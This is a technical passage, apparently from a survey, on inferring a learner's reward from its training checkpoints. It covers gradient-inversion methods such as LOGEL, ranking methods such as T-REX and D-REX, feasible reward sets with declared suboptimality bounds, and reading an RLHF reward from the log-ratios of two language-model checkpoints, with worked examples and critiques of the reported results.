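| Ant, a four-legged walker | 10 to 30, every fifth | 1.53 ± 0.60 |
| Hopper, a one-legged jumper | 10 to 30, every fifth | −0.99 ± 0.78 |

Three of the observers far outperformed the learners they had watched. Jacq and colleagues stopped the learners early, which made scores above 1 easier to reach, and they chose which updates to show the observer for each robot. For comparison, they list scores from two standard inverse reinforcement learning methods, but those methods were given near-optimal demonstrations, so a score of 1 meant something different.

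On Hopper, the observer ended up performing far worse than even the first policy it had seen. Jacq and colleagues suspect that the robot's frequent falls early in training caused this. A fall ends the episode, and the observer may have mistaken these endings for part of the learner's goal.

### Inverting a gradient step

Soft policy improvement replaces the whole policy at once, whereas many learning algorithms change it in small steps. Ramponi and colleagues also object that the method of Jacq and colleagues assumes steady improvement, while human learners often get worse before they get better. Their method, Learning Observing a Gradient not-Expert Learner (LOGEL), assumes that the learner changes its parameters in the direction that raises its expected return fastest. Too long a step in that direction can still lower the return.

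They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + …. Let ψ(θ) be the list of discounted feature totals that a policy with parameters θ can expect to collect. Its expected return is the same weighted sum of these totals. If the learner takes a step of size η up the gradient of the return, then

θ₂ − θ₁ = η J w.

The matrix J is the *Jacobian* of ψ. Each entry is the rate at which one feature total changes with one parameter. The observer can compute J without knowing the reward, because J depends only on the policy and the environment. The observer also knows the two checkpoints and the step size, so the weights w are the only unknowns.

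Each update supplies one equation per parameter, so a policy with 100 parameters gives 100 equations for perhaps five weights. In practice the equations will not agree exactly, and the observer chooses the weights with the smallest total squared error over all the updates:

w = (Σ ηₜ² JₜᵀJₜ)⁻¹ (Σ ηₜ JₜᵀΔₜ),

where Δₜ is the change in the parameters at update t and both sums run over the updates. The inverse exists only if the features respond differently to changes in the policy. If a driver's speed and fuel use always rose and fell together, for example, the observer could not tell which of them she cared about. When the matrix is close to having no inverse, Ramponi and colleagues add a penalty on large weights.

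Two actions are enough to show how the answer depends on the step size. Let action a earn a reward of w and action b earn 0, and let θ be the log-odds of choosing a, so that its probability is p = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ)). The expected reward is pw, and its derivative with respect to θ is p(1 − p)w. If the learner starts at p = 0.5 with w = 1 and η = 2, the update is

θ₂ − θ₁ = 2 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.5,

and p rises to 0.62. An observer who knows the step size recovers w = 0.5 / (2 × 0.25) = 1. An observer who assumes half the true step size, η = 1, recovers 0.5 / (1 × 0.25) = 2, so the inferred gap doubles.

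If the observer gets every step size wrong by the same factor, the inferred weights are all off by a common factor, which doesn't change the best policy. The error is more serious if the learner shortens its steps during training and the observer assumes they stayed the same, because features that mostly drove the later updates will then seem less important than they were.

Ramponi and colleagues therefore estimate the step sizes too. The observer guesses them, solves for the weights, uses those weights to find the step size that best fits each update, and repeats until the estimates converge. Doubling all the step sizes and halving the weights gives the same fit, so the method recovers only the relative sizes of the weights. It also requires every step size to be positive, because otherwise the observer could negate both the weights and the steps and conclude that the learner was moving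 away from what it wanted. This is a version of Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational planner, but knowledge of the update rule can exclude it.

Some observers can infer the reward without a list of features. In *Finite-Sample Bounds for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Passive Langevin Dynamics* (2023), the observer divides each parameter change by the step size to obtain a noisy gradient. A random walk then moves through the parameter space, guided at each point by the gradients recorded nearby. In *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (2020), the walk eventually visits each parameter setting θ with a frequency proportional to exp(R(θ)), where R(θ) is the reward, so the logarithm of the frequency gives R(θ) up to a constant. The method is called passive because the observer can't choose where the learner computes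 its gradients. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), a version with a constant step size can track a reward that changes occasionally during training. When θ parameterizes a policy, these methods show how good each policy is but not which states or actions make it good.

### When the parameters are hidden

An observer without access to the program has to reconstruct each checkpoint from behaviour. Ramponi and colleagues use behavioural cloning to fit each policy's parameters to its own batch of trajectories, then use the differences between the fitted parameters in place of the real changes. They estimate the Jacobian from the same trajectories. The observer could in principle fit the policies, step sizes and weights together, but would have to differentiate the return as many times as there are updates.

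Subtracting one estimated policy from another magnifies the errors. In the two-action example, 1,000 actions from each of two policies near p = 0.5 give the difference in log-odds a standard error of about 0.09. That error is tolerable for an update of 0.5 but nearly twice the size of an update of 0.05. Reducing it to half the smaller update would take roughly 13,000 actions from each policy. For policies whose actions follow a normal distribution, Ramponi and colleagues prove that after a single update the error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of trajectories.

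Errors in the Jacobian are harder to remove. The bound that Ramponi and colleagues prove for several updates has one part that shrinks as the observer sees more of them and another that shrinks only with more trajectories per checkpoint. The two-action example shows why. If the true slope is 0.25 at every checkpoint and the observer's estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.125, the least-squares estimate of the gap approaches

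0.25² / (0.25² + 0.125²) = 0.8

times the true gap, however many checkpoints there are. Overestimates and underestimates of the slope don't cancel, because the formula squares them. Noise in the learner's own gradient is less harmful, since it affects only the parameter changes and averages out over many updates.

Ramponi and colleagues tested the method in a grid world with five kinds of region, whose reward weights were −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. When the observer knew the parameters and had enough trajectories to estimate the gradient well, one update was enough to recover the weights. With only five trajectories of 20 steps per checkpoint, the estimate needed several updates and improved as the number of updates rose from two to ten. They conclude that the bias had little effect in practice. However, they normalised both sets of weights before comparing them, which would hide any shrinkage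 that affected all the weights equally.

In a second test, the observer had only the learners' trajectories. The learners used Q-learning, soft policy improvement, soft value iteration and a policy-gradient algorithm. LOGEL recovered the weights of all four. The method of Jacq and colleagues failed on the policy-gradient learner and needed more updates than LOGEL for Q-learning and soft value iteration. Behavioural cloning only reproduced the last policy.

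Ramponi and colleagues also used two of the MuJoCo robots, Reacher and Hopper, with ten runs of each. The observer saw updates 10 to 20 of a PPO learner, because the earlier ones were too noisy, and then trained from the learner's starting point. LOGEL found a good reward for both robots, though the observer learned slowly from the one for Reacher. The method of Jacq and colleagues failed on Hopper again. T-REX, a method that learns from a ranking of trajectories, did fairly well on Hopper and failed on Reacher. Ramponi and colleagues call the comparison with T-REX unfair, because T-REX was not designed for this problem. LOGEL also had an advantage on Hopper, where its reward was a weighted sum of only two features, the distance moved and the squared size of the action, whereas the other two methods had to learn a reward with a neural network.

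A preliminary test on a traffic simulator gives numbers for the weights. A simulated car learned to enter a busy road, and the observer saw ten updates. The car followed adjustable rules and didn't use the gradient method that LOGEL assumes.

| Feature | True weight | Recovered weight |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 0.0017 | 0.0401 |
| Jerky acceleration | 0.0003 | 0.0174 |
| Harsh slowing | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
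| Crash | 0.9980 | 0.9424 |

Ramponi and colleagues describe the two sets of weights as quite similar, and the observer found that crashes matter most. But the recovered trade-offs are much less accurate. A crash counts about 590 times as much as one unit of time under the true weights, but only about 24 times under the recovered weights. A car trained on the recovered reward would take more risks to save time.

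### Working from one continuous stream of trajectories

In the methods so far, the observer knew which trajectories came from which policy. A learner that updates after every step or episode produces at most one trajectory per policy, which is too little data to clone the policy. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues therefore group consecutive trajectories into bundles and treat each bundle as if a single policy had produced it. They assume that the learner uses REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, with a small learning rate that the observer knows. The policy then barely changes within a bundle, so treating it as fixed introduces little error.

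The observer clones one policy per bundle, then trains a neural network to predict the reward for each state, so the observer need not choose features in advance. For a given step, the network's prediction times the gradient of the cloned policy should match the change in parameters from one bundle to the next, and training reduces the mismatch. The formula for this mismatch omits the learning rate, so the network can recover the reward only up to scale.

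Larger bundles give more data per policy but mix policies that differ more. If consecutive policies differ by at most ε in total variation (the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of actions), Sivakumar and colleagues bound the expected squared error of the cloned policy by

4γ(B − 1)ε / (1 − γ) + 4 log(|Π|/δ) / (BT) + 2ε²(B − 1)².

B is the number of trajectories in a bundle, T is the number of steps in each trajectory, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and δ sets the confidence level. The middle term falls as B grows, while the other two rise. With the experiment's values, B = 15 and γ = 0.999, the first term alone exceeds 1 unless ε is below about 0.00002. The squared error cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative for learners that change faster than that. The proof also assumes that the policies in a bundle are independent, although each is an update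 of the previous one.

Neural networks with very different parameters can produce the same policy, so if the observer cloned each bundle from scratch, the differences between the clones' parameters might not reflect the agent's learning. Sivakumar and colleagues start each clone from the previous one and use only the last layer of the network to infer the reward.

Sivakumar and colleagues' learner had to cross a seven-by-seven grid from the top left to the bottom right, with a reward of 20 at the goal and penalties of 2 to 5 elsewhere. They divided the record of 5,000 trajectories, each 15 steps long, into 333 bundles. A policy trained on the inferred reward averaged 57.8, compared with 57.5 for one trained on the true reward. The observer did not need to know the exact size of the learner's network, which had 16 hidden units. Clones with 8 or 24 units did equally well, but the average fell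 to 46.9 with 32 units and to 52.2 with an extra layer. When the researchers spaced out the data to make the policies in a bundle less dependent on each other, the average was 54.6.

The observer began to recover the general shape of the reward from only the first 50 bundles, or 15% of the training record. Sivakumar and colleagues judged this from a coloured map of the grid and gave no score for a policy trained on the early estimate. Across ten repetitions with the full record, the estimates varied most for squares the learner had rarely visited, such as the bottom-left corner. Sivakumar and colleagues did not compare their method with LOGEL or any other form of inverse reinforcement learning. In all three papers, the observer was tested in the same environment where the learner had trained, so the scores would not have revealed an error in the potential.

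### When inversion goes wrong

Late in training, the learner's behaviour is close to its best and the updates become tiny. In the two-action example, the slope p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.0099 at p = 0.99. With η = 2, an error of 0.02 in the measured change of θ shifts the inferred gap by 0.04 at p = 0.5 and by about 1 at p = 0.99. Early updates are larger but often noisier, which is why both robot studies left out the start of training.

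Momentum makes each update depend on past gradients as well as the current one. Many training programs move the parameters along a running sum of gradients, for example by adding each new gradient to 0.9 times the previous sum. If the gradient stays at 1, the sum approaches 10, and an observer who doesn't know about the momentum will infer a reward ten times too large. If the gradient then switches to −1, the parameters keep moving in the old direction for six more updates, and the observer will get the sign wrong each time. An observer who has every checkpoint and knows the factor of 0.9 can correct for this by subtracting 0.9 times the previous change from the current one. This isn't possible if engineers saved only every thousandth checkpoint, as they might for a large language model. None of the three papers tests the effect of momentum separately.

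The choice of update rule can matter even more. Suppose a gradient learner strongly favors the worse of two actions, and one update raises the probability of the better action from 0.10 to 0.15. An observer who assumes a complete soft improvement with β = 1 will infer a reward gap of log(0.15/0.85) = −1.73 and conclude that the better action is worse. The soft formula depends on the updated policy's probabilities, which still favor the worse action. LOGEL uses the direction of the change, so it gets the sign right for any positive step size. This kind of error in the soft formula may be why the method of Jacq and colleagues failed on the policy-gradient learner in the grid world.

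LOGEL worked on Q-learning and PPO learners in a few simulations, so the update rule it assumes doesn't have to be exactly right, but nobody has established how wrong the rule can be. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for an observer who knows only that the learner's average regret shrinks to zero. Their guarantee covers identifying the best action, but not estimating how much worse the others are.

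## Using checkpoints as demonstrations of unequal quality

An observer who does not know how a program updates its policy may still know something about how good each checkpoint is. For example, an instructor watching the driver practise can tell that this week's laps were better than last week's without knowing how she learns. Ranking methods use only the order of the checkpoints from worst to best. A newer method uses an upper bound on how far each checkpoint's policy falls short of the best one.

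### Learning a reward from a ranking

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation, or T-REX. The observer has a list of trajectories ordered from worst to best and trains a neural network to assign a reward to each state, so that better trajectories receive higher totals. The network sees the states but not the actions. For a worse trajectory τ₁ and a better one τ₂, the Bradley–Terry model of preferences gives the probability of ranking them correctly as

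P(τ₂ beats τ₁) = exp(R̂(τ₂)) / (exp(R̂(τ₁)) + exp(R̂(τ₂))),

where R̂(τ) is the sum of the predicted rewards along τ. Training minimises −log P over many pairs. If the network predicts totals of 3 and 5, P is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it predicts them the wrong way round, the loss is 2.13. A reward of zero everywhere gives every pair a loss of 0.69, so a single comparison is enough to count against it. But once every pair is in the right order, doubling all the rewards lowers the loss further. The size of the predicted differences therefore depends partly on when training stops.

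A dozen trajectories form only 66 pairs, too few to train a network. Brown and colleagues therefore cut the trajectories into fragments and labeled each pair of fragments by the ranking of the trajectories they came from. Some labels will be wrong, because a poor trajectory can contain a good stretch. In most of the Atari games they tested, they required the fragment from the better trajectory to start no earlier than the fragment from the worse one, which encourages rewards that rise as the game progresses.

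The demonstrations came from checkpoints of a PPO learner trained on the true reward for three simulated robots. The learner's policy was saved every five updates, and each checkpoint supplied one trajectory. The observer received only the worst trajectories. A new policy was then trained on the inferred reward plus the simulator's standard penalty for large joint forces. The table shows how far the robots travelled.

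| Robot and demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX, ranked by true return | T-REX, ranked by order of training | PPO trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 | 199.1 |
| Hopper, worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 15.9 |
| Ant, worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 182.2 |
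| Ant, worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 182.2 |

The fourth column matters most for an observer of a learning history, because its results rely on the assumption that later checkpoints are better instead of the true ranking. This assumption worked nearly as well as the true ranking for HalfCheetah and Hopper. The method still used some knowledge of the true reward, since Brown and colleagues had used true returns to pick out the worst trajectories. On Ant, the inferred reward tracked the true one poorly, and with 40 demonstrations the new policy did much worse than the best demonstration.

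Given twelve trajectories per game, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. On Breakout, it scored 221, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. On Hero, a maze game with several objectives, it scored 0, compared with 13,235 for the best demonstration. T-REX's scores are averages for the best of three training runs.

T-REX also tolerated some mistakes in the ranking. On Hopper, it still performed well with about 15% of pairs in the wrong order. When Brown and colleagues asked online workers to compare videos of the Atari trajectories, the workers' majority labels agreed with the true scores on 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. Trained on these labels, T-REX still beat the demonstrations in five of the eight games.

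### Making a ranking by adding noise

An observer with only one checkpoint, or several of similar quality, can create worse versions of it. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, call this disturbance-based reward extrapolation, or D-REX. It has three steps:

1. The observer clones the demonstrator's policy from its trajectories.
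2. The observer runs the clone at several noise levels, replacing each action with a random one with probability ε.
3. The observer ranks the resulting trajectories by noise level, with the least noisy at the top, and applies T-REX.

The method assumes that the demonstrator does better than chance and that more noise makes it worse. In tests on two robots and seven Atari games, performance did fall almost steadily as noise increased. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that this may not hold in more complex settings.

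Policies trained on the inferred rewards beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. HalfCheetah's return rose from 188 to 973, and Hopper's from 1,168 to 2,072, though with a standard deviation of 1,574. On Q*bert the score rose from 850 to 22,544, because the policy found a known loophole in the game. On Pong it fell from 14 to −9.5.

Brown and colleagues also prove a condition under which such a policy must beat the demonstrator. The demonstrator's return has to fall short of the best possible return by more than

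D + 2e / (1 − γ).

Here e is the largest error in the inferred reward for any state, and D is the largest difference between the discounted feature totals of the new policy and those of the best policy. With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the second term is 2. A poor demonstrator is therefore easier to beat than a good one, and small errors in the reward matter more when the learner plans far ahead. The observer cannot check the condition without knowing the true reward.

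### Features that merely increase with training

A ranking shows which trajectories are better but not why. Suppose that a robot's checkpoints cover 10, 20 and 30 metres, and that it leans forward by 2, 4 and 6 degrees as it speeds up. A reward for leaning and a reward for distance both rank the three correctly, and further checkpoints from the same run will not distinguish the two rewards if lean and distance keep rising together. A robot trained on the reward for leaning might just fall forward.

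Brown and colleagues calculate that each random comparison should eliminate about half of the remaining incorrect rewards, so seven would eliminate 99% of the incorrect rewards. They acknowledge that an observer cannot obtain such comparisons in practice. Comparisons between checkpoints from one run are far from random, because the checkpoints tend to differ from each other in the same ways.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a game where the coin is always on the right. An agent trained on it can confuse running to the right with getting the coin. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) demonstrates similar failures on three benchmark tasks, where rewards learned from preferences led to undesirable behaviour.

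Survival is a common confound, since better players usually last longer. In the T-REX experiments, the reward inferred for Pong favoured long games that nobody clearly won or lost. The D-REX rewards often included a small bonus for staying alive, and some policies sat at the start screen to collect it. To counter this, Brown and colleagues added trajectories in which the player does nothing and ranked them last. They also trained policies on a reward of 1 per time step. These scored 0 on Enduro and 1 on Seaquest, where D-REX scored 248 and 801, so D-REX had learned more than survival in those games. On Pong, the survival reward did better than D-REX.

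The rule about when fragments start can introduce a similar error. If the better trajectory's fragment never starts earlier than the worse one's, a reward equal to the number of steps elapsed will rank every pair correctly except for ties. If the screen shows how long the game has lasted, a network could learn this reward whatever the player was trying to do.

### Declaring how far each policy falls short

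A ranking is also unavailable when the policies are equally good at different things. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) instead ask the observer to declare a limit ε, for each policy, on how far its average reward falls below the best possible. The observer keeps every reward function consistent with all these limits. This extends the feasible reward set of an optimal demonstrator, for whom ε is zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* also uses imperfect demonstrators, but alongside an optimal one.

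The method describes each policy by its *occupancy measure* d(s, a), the normalised discounted frequency with which it visits each state and action. The entries add up to one, and the policy's average reward is

r·d = Σ d(s, a) r(s, a),

which is its expected return multiplied by 1 − γ. The shortfall of d under a reward r is the highest average reward that any policy could earn, minus r·d. To fix the scale, Kim and colleagues require the rewards to be non-negative and to add up to one over all states and actions.

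A reward r belongs to the set if there is also a value v(s) for each state that satisfies these linear constraints:

- v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′) for every state s and action a;
- (1 − γ) Σ μ(s) v(s) − r·dₖ ≤ εₖ for every policy k.

μ(s) is the probability that an episode starts in state s. The first constraint makes v at least the value of the best policy. The second then limits how far policy k can fall below that value. The observer knows P, μ, dₖ and εₖ, so only r and v are unknown, and a standard linear programming solver can search the set.

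In a problem with a single state, d is just the list of action probabilities. Suppose that checkpoint A takes actions a, b and c with probabilities 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and checkpoint B takes them with probabilities 0.8, 0 and 0.2. The observer declares ε = 0.2 for both. Consider the reward (0.4, 0.6, 0), which favours b. Checkpoint A earns 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44, which is 0.16 below the maximum of 0.6, so the reward is consistent with the ε declared for A. Checkpoint B earns 0.32, which is 0.28 below the maximum, so the ε declared for B rules the reward out.

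Each new policy adds a constraint, so the set can only shrink or stay the same. Kim and colleagues prove that it shrinks if the new declaration satisfies

ε < α / |Z|,

where Z is the set of state–action pairs that earlier policies visited and α is the share of the new policy's occupancy that falls outside Z. With 20 pairs already visited and α = 0.2, ε must be below 0.2/20 = 0.01.

The proof assigns a reward of 1/20 to each pair that the earlier policies visit and zero to everything else. Every earlier policy then earns 0.05, the most that any policy can earn, so this reward is consistent with all the earlier declarations. The new policy spends only 80% of its time on those pairs and earns 0.04. If the observer declares that the new policy falls short of the optimum by less than 0.01, that declaration rules out this reward.

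This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The set shrinks exactly when ε is smaller than the new policy's largest shortfall across the rewards still in the set. A policy that visits nothing new can therefore still shrink the set if it visits familiar states in different proportions.

### Two guarantees without an optimal policy

A smaller set is useful only if the rewards left in it are good. Let d* be the occupancy measure of the truly optimal policy. Kim and colleagues define the *gap* as the most that d* falls short of optimal under any reward in the set. If the gap is zero, every remaining reward makes this policy optimal. Both their theorems assume that the declarations do not exclude any reward the observer hopes to recover.

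The first theorem covers policies that are close to optimal, individually or when averaged:

gap ≤ min (‖d − d*‖₁ + ε),

where the minimum runs over all weighted averages of the pairs (dₖ, εₖ), and ‖d − d*‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between the two occupancy measures. If action a is truly the best in the example, d* is (1, 0, 0). Checkpoint A is at a distance of 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 from it, so the gap is at most 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The actual gap is 0.25, which the reward (1/6, 5/12, 5/12) produces. That reward ranks a last, so these two declarations do not even establish which action is best.

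The second theorem does not need any policy close to the best. The gap is at most δ if, for every reward r that gives d* a shortfall above δ, there are a policy k and a reward r′ that makes d* optimal such that

(r − r′)·(d* − dₖ) > 0 and εₖ − δ ≤ shortfall of dₖ under r′ ≤ εₖ.

The proof splits the shortfall of policy k under r into three parts:

shortfall of d* under r + (r − r′)·(d* − dₖ) + shortfall of dₖ under r′.

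The first part is greater than δ, the second is positive and the third is at least εₖ − δ. Their sum therefore exceeds εₖ, so r violates the declaration for policy k. Policy k's disadvantage against d* is already close to the limit εₖ under r′, and moving from r′ to r pushes it over. For any δ > 0, a finite number of policies is enough if suitable ones exist.

As a rough illustration, suppose each student at a driving school has mastered a different bend of a circuit. None of them drives the whole circuit well, but together their records can rule out rewards that no single record would.

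### Where maximum entropy and ranking go wrong

Kim and colleagues construct cases in which the intersection of the sets succeeds while two other estimators keep a large error. The first, a maximum-entropy estimator, treats each demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational with its own fixed β and finds the reward that makes all their actions most likely.

Suppose there are two actions, a and b, and a is truly better. A good demonstrator chooses a 99% of the time, and the observer declares ε = 0.01 for it. Two bad demonstrators always choose b, and the observer declares ε = 1 for them, which rules out nothing. If β = 1 for all three, the estimator matches the pooled frequency of a, 0.33, and makes b better by log(0.67/0.33) ≈ 0.71. The good demonstrator's declaration limits b's advantage in the feasible set to 0.01/0.99 ≈ 0.01.

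Giving the bad demonstrators a lower β only means that more of them are needed to make b appear better. With β = 10 for the good demonstrator and 0.1 for each bad one, 204 bad demonstrators are enough to make b appear better by at least 0.5. The argument requires β to be above zero, so an observer who knew that the bad demonstrators' choices meant nothing could set their β to zero and ignore them.

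The ranking example has three actions. The best demonstrator always takes a, the worst always takes c, and two middling ones take b 99% of the time and a otherwise. The observer learns that the best demonstrator and the two middling ones each beat the worst. The rewards must add up to one, and rewarding b improves two comparisons while rewarding a mainly improves one, so the ranking estimator assigns all the reward to b. The best demonstrator's policy then has a shortfall of 1, the largest possible. The feasible set avoids this because the observer has declared the best demonstrator optimal.

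This case leaves out the two comparisons between the best demonstrator and the middling ones, which makes it weaker evidence against ranking. If the observer adds them, the same estimator assigns the whole reward to a. An observer who ranks checkpoints from a single run would normally have every comparison. The example does show that a partial ranking can favour whatever the most common middling policy does.

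### A grid world and a language model

The first experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals, each carrying the agent from its entrance to a fixed exit. An agent that knew the portals could take shortcuts. In one version, demonstrator 1 knew one portal, demonstrator 2 knew two, and so on up to 20. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal, different from everyone else's. The observer saw 100 trajectories of 40 steps from each demonstrator and chose the reward from the feasible set that best separated the demonstrators from a poor baseline policy. The table gives the shortfall of the truly optimal policy under the recovered reward, averaged over 20 maps.

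| Demonstrators | Feasible set, 1 demonstrator | Feasible set, 20 | Maximum entropy, 1 demonstrator | Maximum entropy, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a different portal | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second row is more impressive because no demonstrator came close to the best policy. Checkpoints from one learner are probably more like the first row, because later ones tend to keep what earlier ones learned. Kim and colleagues left out the ranking estimator, which they say did worse than both methods and needs a strict order.

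They declared ε = 0.1 for every demonstrator in both versions, even the one who knew all 20 portals. At that value, the simple shrinkage condition holds only if earlier demonstrators visited fewer than ten state–action pairs, and they must have visited far more. The improvement therefore depends on the weaker, exact condition.

In the second experiment, a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, learned to score solutions to arithmetic questions. Each solution was a chain of one to five calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and raising to a power. Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The model was too large for an exact linear program, so Kim and colleagues trained it with penalties for breaking the constraints. On 200 new questions, they then measured how often the model scored the correct solution above one with a single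 wrong tool name.

The model preferred the correct solution 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five. The maximum-entropy version averaged 32.3%, worse than guessing. Part of the difference may come from the baseline, a solution with "unknown" for every tool. The feasible-set method rewards whatever distinguishes the demonstrators' solutions from this baseline, so it already favours correct tool names, whereas the maximum-entropy version was fitted only to the demonstrators' solutions. In both experiments, the demonstrators were artificial specialists rather than successive checkpoints of one learner.

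### Bounds that are too tight or too loose

These results depend on declarations that the observer may have no good way to make. In the example with checkpoints A and B, suppose the true reward is 1 for action a and 0 for the others, so that both checkpoints fall short by exactly 0.2. If the observer declares 0.3 instead of 0.2, the true reward stays in the set, but the gap rises from 0.25 to 0.375. If the observer declares 1, no rewards are excluded from the set.

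Tight bounds are more dangerous because they can exclude the true reward, as happens if the observer declares a bound of 0.1. The remaining rewards give action a at most 2/3, with 1/6 each for b and c, so a's advantage over each is at most half its true size. If the observer declares both checkpoints optimal, the only remaining reward is 1/3 for every action. The observer then concludes that the learner is indifferent between the actions, because it has treated the learner's mistakes as preferences.

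The linear program does not detect this. A constant reward gives every policy a shortfall of zero, so it satisfies any set of declarations, and the set of feasible rewards is never empty. The gap doesn't help either, because the best policy has no shortfall under a constant reward. The measure in the grid-world table has the same limitation, since it shows whether the right policy does well under the recovered reward but not whether that reward is correct. One sign of the problem is that no reward in the set clearly separates the demonstrators from the baseline.

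Combining the two kinds of evidence reveals some errors. If the observer knows that policy i beats policy j by a margin of at least m, Kim and colleagues add the linear constraint r·(dᵢ − dⱼ) ≥ m. Any positive margin excludes the constant reward, so the set of feasible rewards can become empty, which means the declarations conflict. For example, if a later checkpoint beats an earlier one by 0.1, the earlier one cannot be within 0.05 of the best.

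Theory can sometimes bound a demonstrator's loss. If a no-regret learner in a single-state problem loses at most √T in total over T steps, its average loss over 10,000 steps is at most 0.01 per step, and an observer could treat the whole run as one demonstrator with ε = 0.01. This doesn't bound the loss of any particular checkpoint, and the last one could be worse than the average.

Test scores and expert judgements are more widely available, but they have to be converted. An engineer who knows that a checkpoint reaches 90% of the best score still has to express the missing 10% on a scale where all the rewards add up to one, and that conversion depends on the unknown reward. When no bound is available, Kim and colleagues suggest that the observer start with a loose ε and tighten it while monitoring the constraint penalties and performance on validation data. They call for a more principled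 way of choosing ε, since measuring validation performance already requires some independent knowledge of what the learner was trying to do.

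## Reconstructing a language model's training objective from its checkpoints

Some developers publish two checkpoints of a language model, one saved before reinforcement learning and one after. An observer with both knows that the training roughly maximised an unknown reward minus a penalty for moving too far from the first checkpoint, though they may not know how far either checkpoint falls short of the best policy. If the training came close to that maximum, the observer can work backwards from the two policies to estimate the reward.

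*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a decision process with a missing reward. The state is the text so far, and an action is the next *token*, a word or part of one. Each action adds its token to the text, so an observer knows the transitions exactly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), engineers supply the missing reward with a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer. They then train the language model to score well on it. Outsiders usually see neither the reward model nor the training log.

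Thousands of updates may separate the two checkpoints, so the observer can't use the methods of Jacq and colleagues and Ramponi and colleagues, which invert a single learning step. The calculation relies on where training ended up rather than on the individual updates.

### The log-ratio of two policies

Let π_ref be the *reference policy*, the model before reinforcement learning, and π the model afterwards. Training maximises the expected total, over all steps, of

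r(s, a) − λ log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)).

The penalty weight λ sets how much reward the model must gain to justify a change in its behaviour. (Most papers call it β, but it plays the part of 1/β in the Boltzmann rule.) There is no discounting. Let Q(s, a) be the reward for action a plus the expected value of the next state, with future penalties already subtracted. In each state, the best policy then maximises

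Σ π(a|s) [Q(s, a) − λ log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s))].

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another can't raise this sum. That is true only if the expression in brackets is the same for every action. Its average over actions is therefore the same number, and that average is the value of the state, V(s). Rearranging gives

λ log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

The right-hand side is the advantage of action a. If λ is 0.1 and training raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the token's advantage is 0.1 × log 2 = 0.069. If there is only one other token, its probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6, so its advantage is 0.1 × log 0.75 = −0.029. The first token is worth 0.098 more than the second. An observer who doesn't know λ can rank the two tokens but can't tell how large the difference is.

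Ordinary advantages average zero under the policy they are computed for. The advantages here average 0.4 × 0.069 − 0.6 × 0.029 ≈ 0.010, because V(s) has the penalty subtracted. This small surplus accumulates with every token, so adding up log-ratios tends to favour longer texts.

### An advantage is not a reward

Writing out Q shows what the log-ratio contains:

λ log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)] − V(s),

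where E is the average over possible next states. This is the true reward with potential shaping, and the potential is V. A token that earns nothing itself can have a large advantage because it leads towards a good answer. The potential also depends on the environment, so the same token could have a different advantage if the model had different tools, even under the same reward.

When a model writes a response without outside input, the next state is certain, so the potentials cancel when the log-ratios are summed. The sum is the total reward minus V(s₀), the value of the prompt. An observer can therefore compare the total rewards of two complete responses to the same prompt, but cannot tell how each reward was spread over the tokens.

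This cancellation fails when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a booking agent's only sensible action is to search for a free seat, and the search succeeds half the time. Finding a seat is worth 1 and finding none is worth 0, so the state before the search is worth 0.5. The search has an advantage of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 whatever it finds. The log-ratios measure only the quality of the agent's decisions, so they are the same whether the search succeeds or fails.

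The equality also fails if training stops early. If the token's probability would eventually have reached 0.4 but had only reached 0.3, the observer would calculate 0.1 × log 1.5 = 0.041 and underestimate the advantage by about 40%. The error can vary between tokens, because training may have barely changed the model's behavior in situations that seldom came up. The observer can't detect this from the two checkpoints, because any pair of policies that give every action some probability fits the formula exactly for some reward. A half-trained model therefore looks like a fully trained model with weaker preferences.

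### Scoring the steps of an agent

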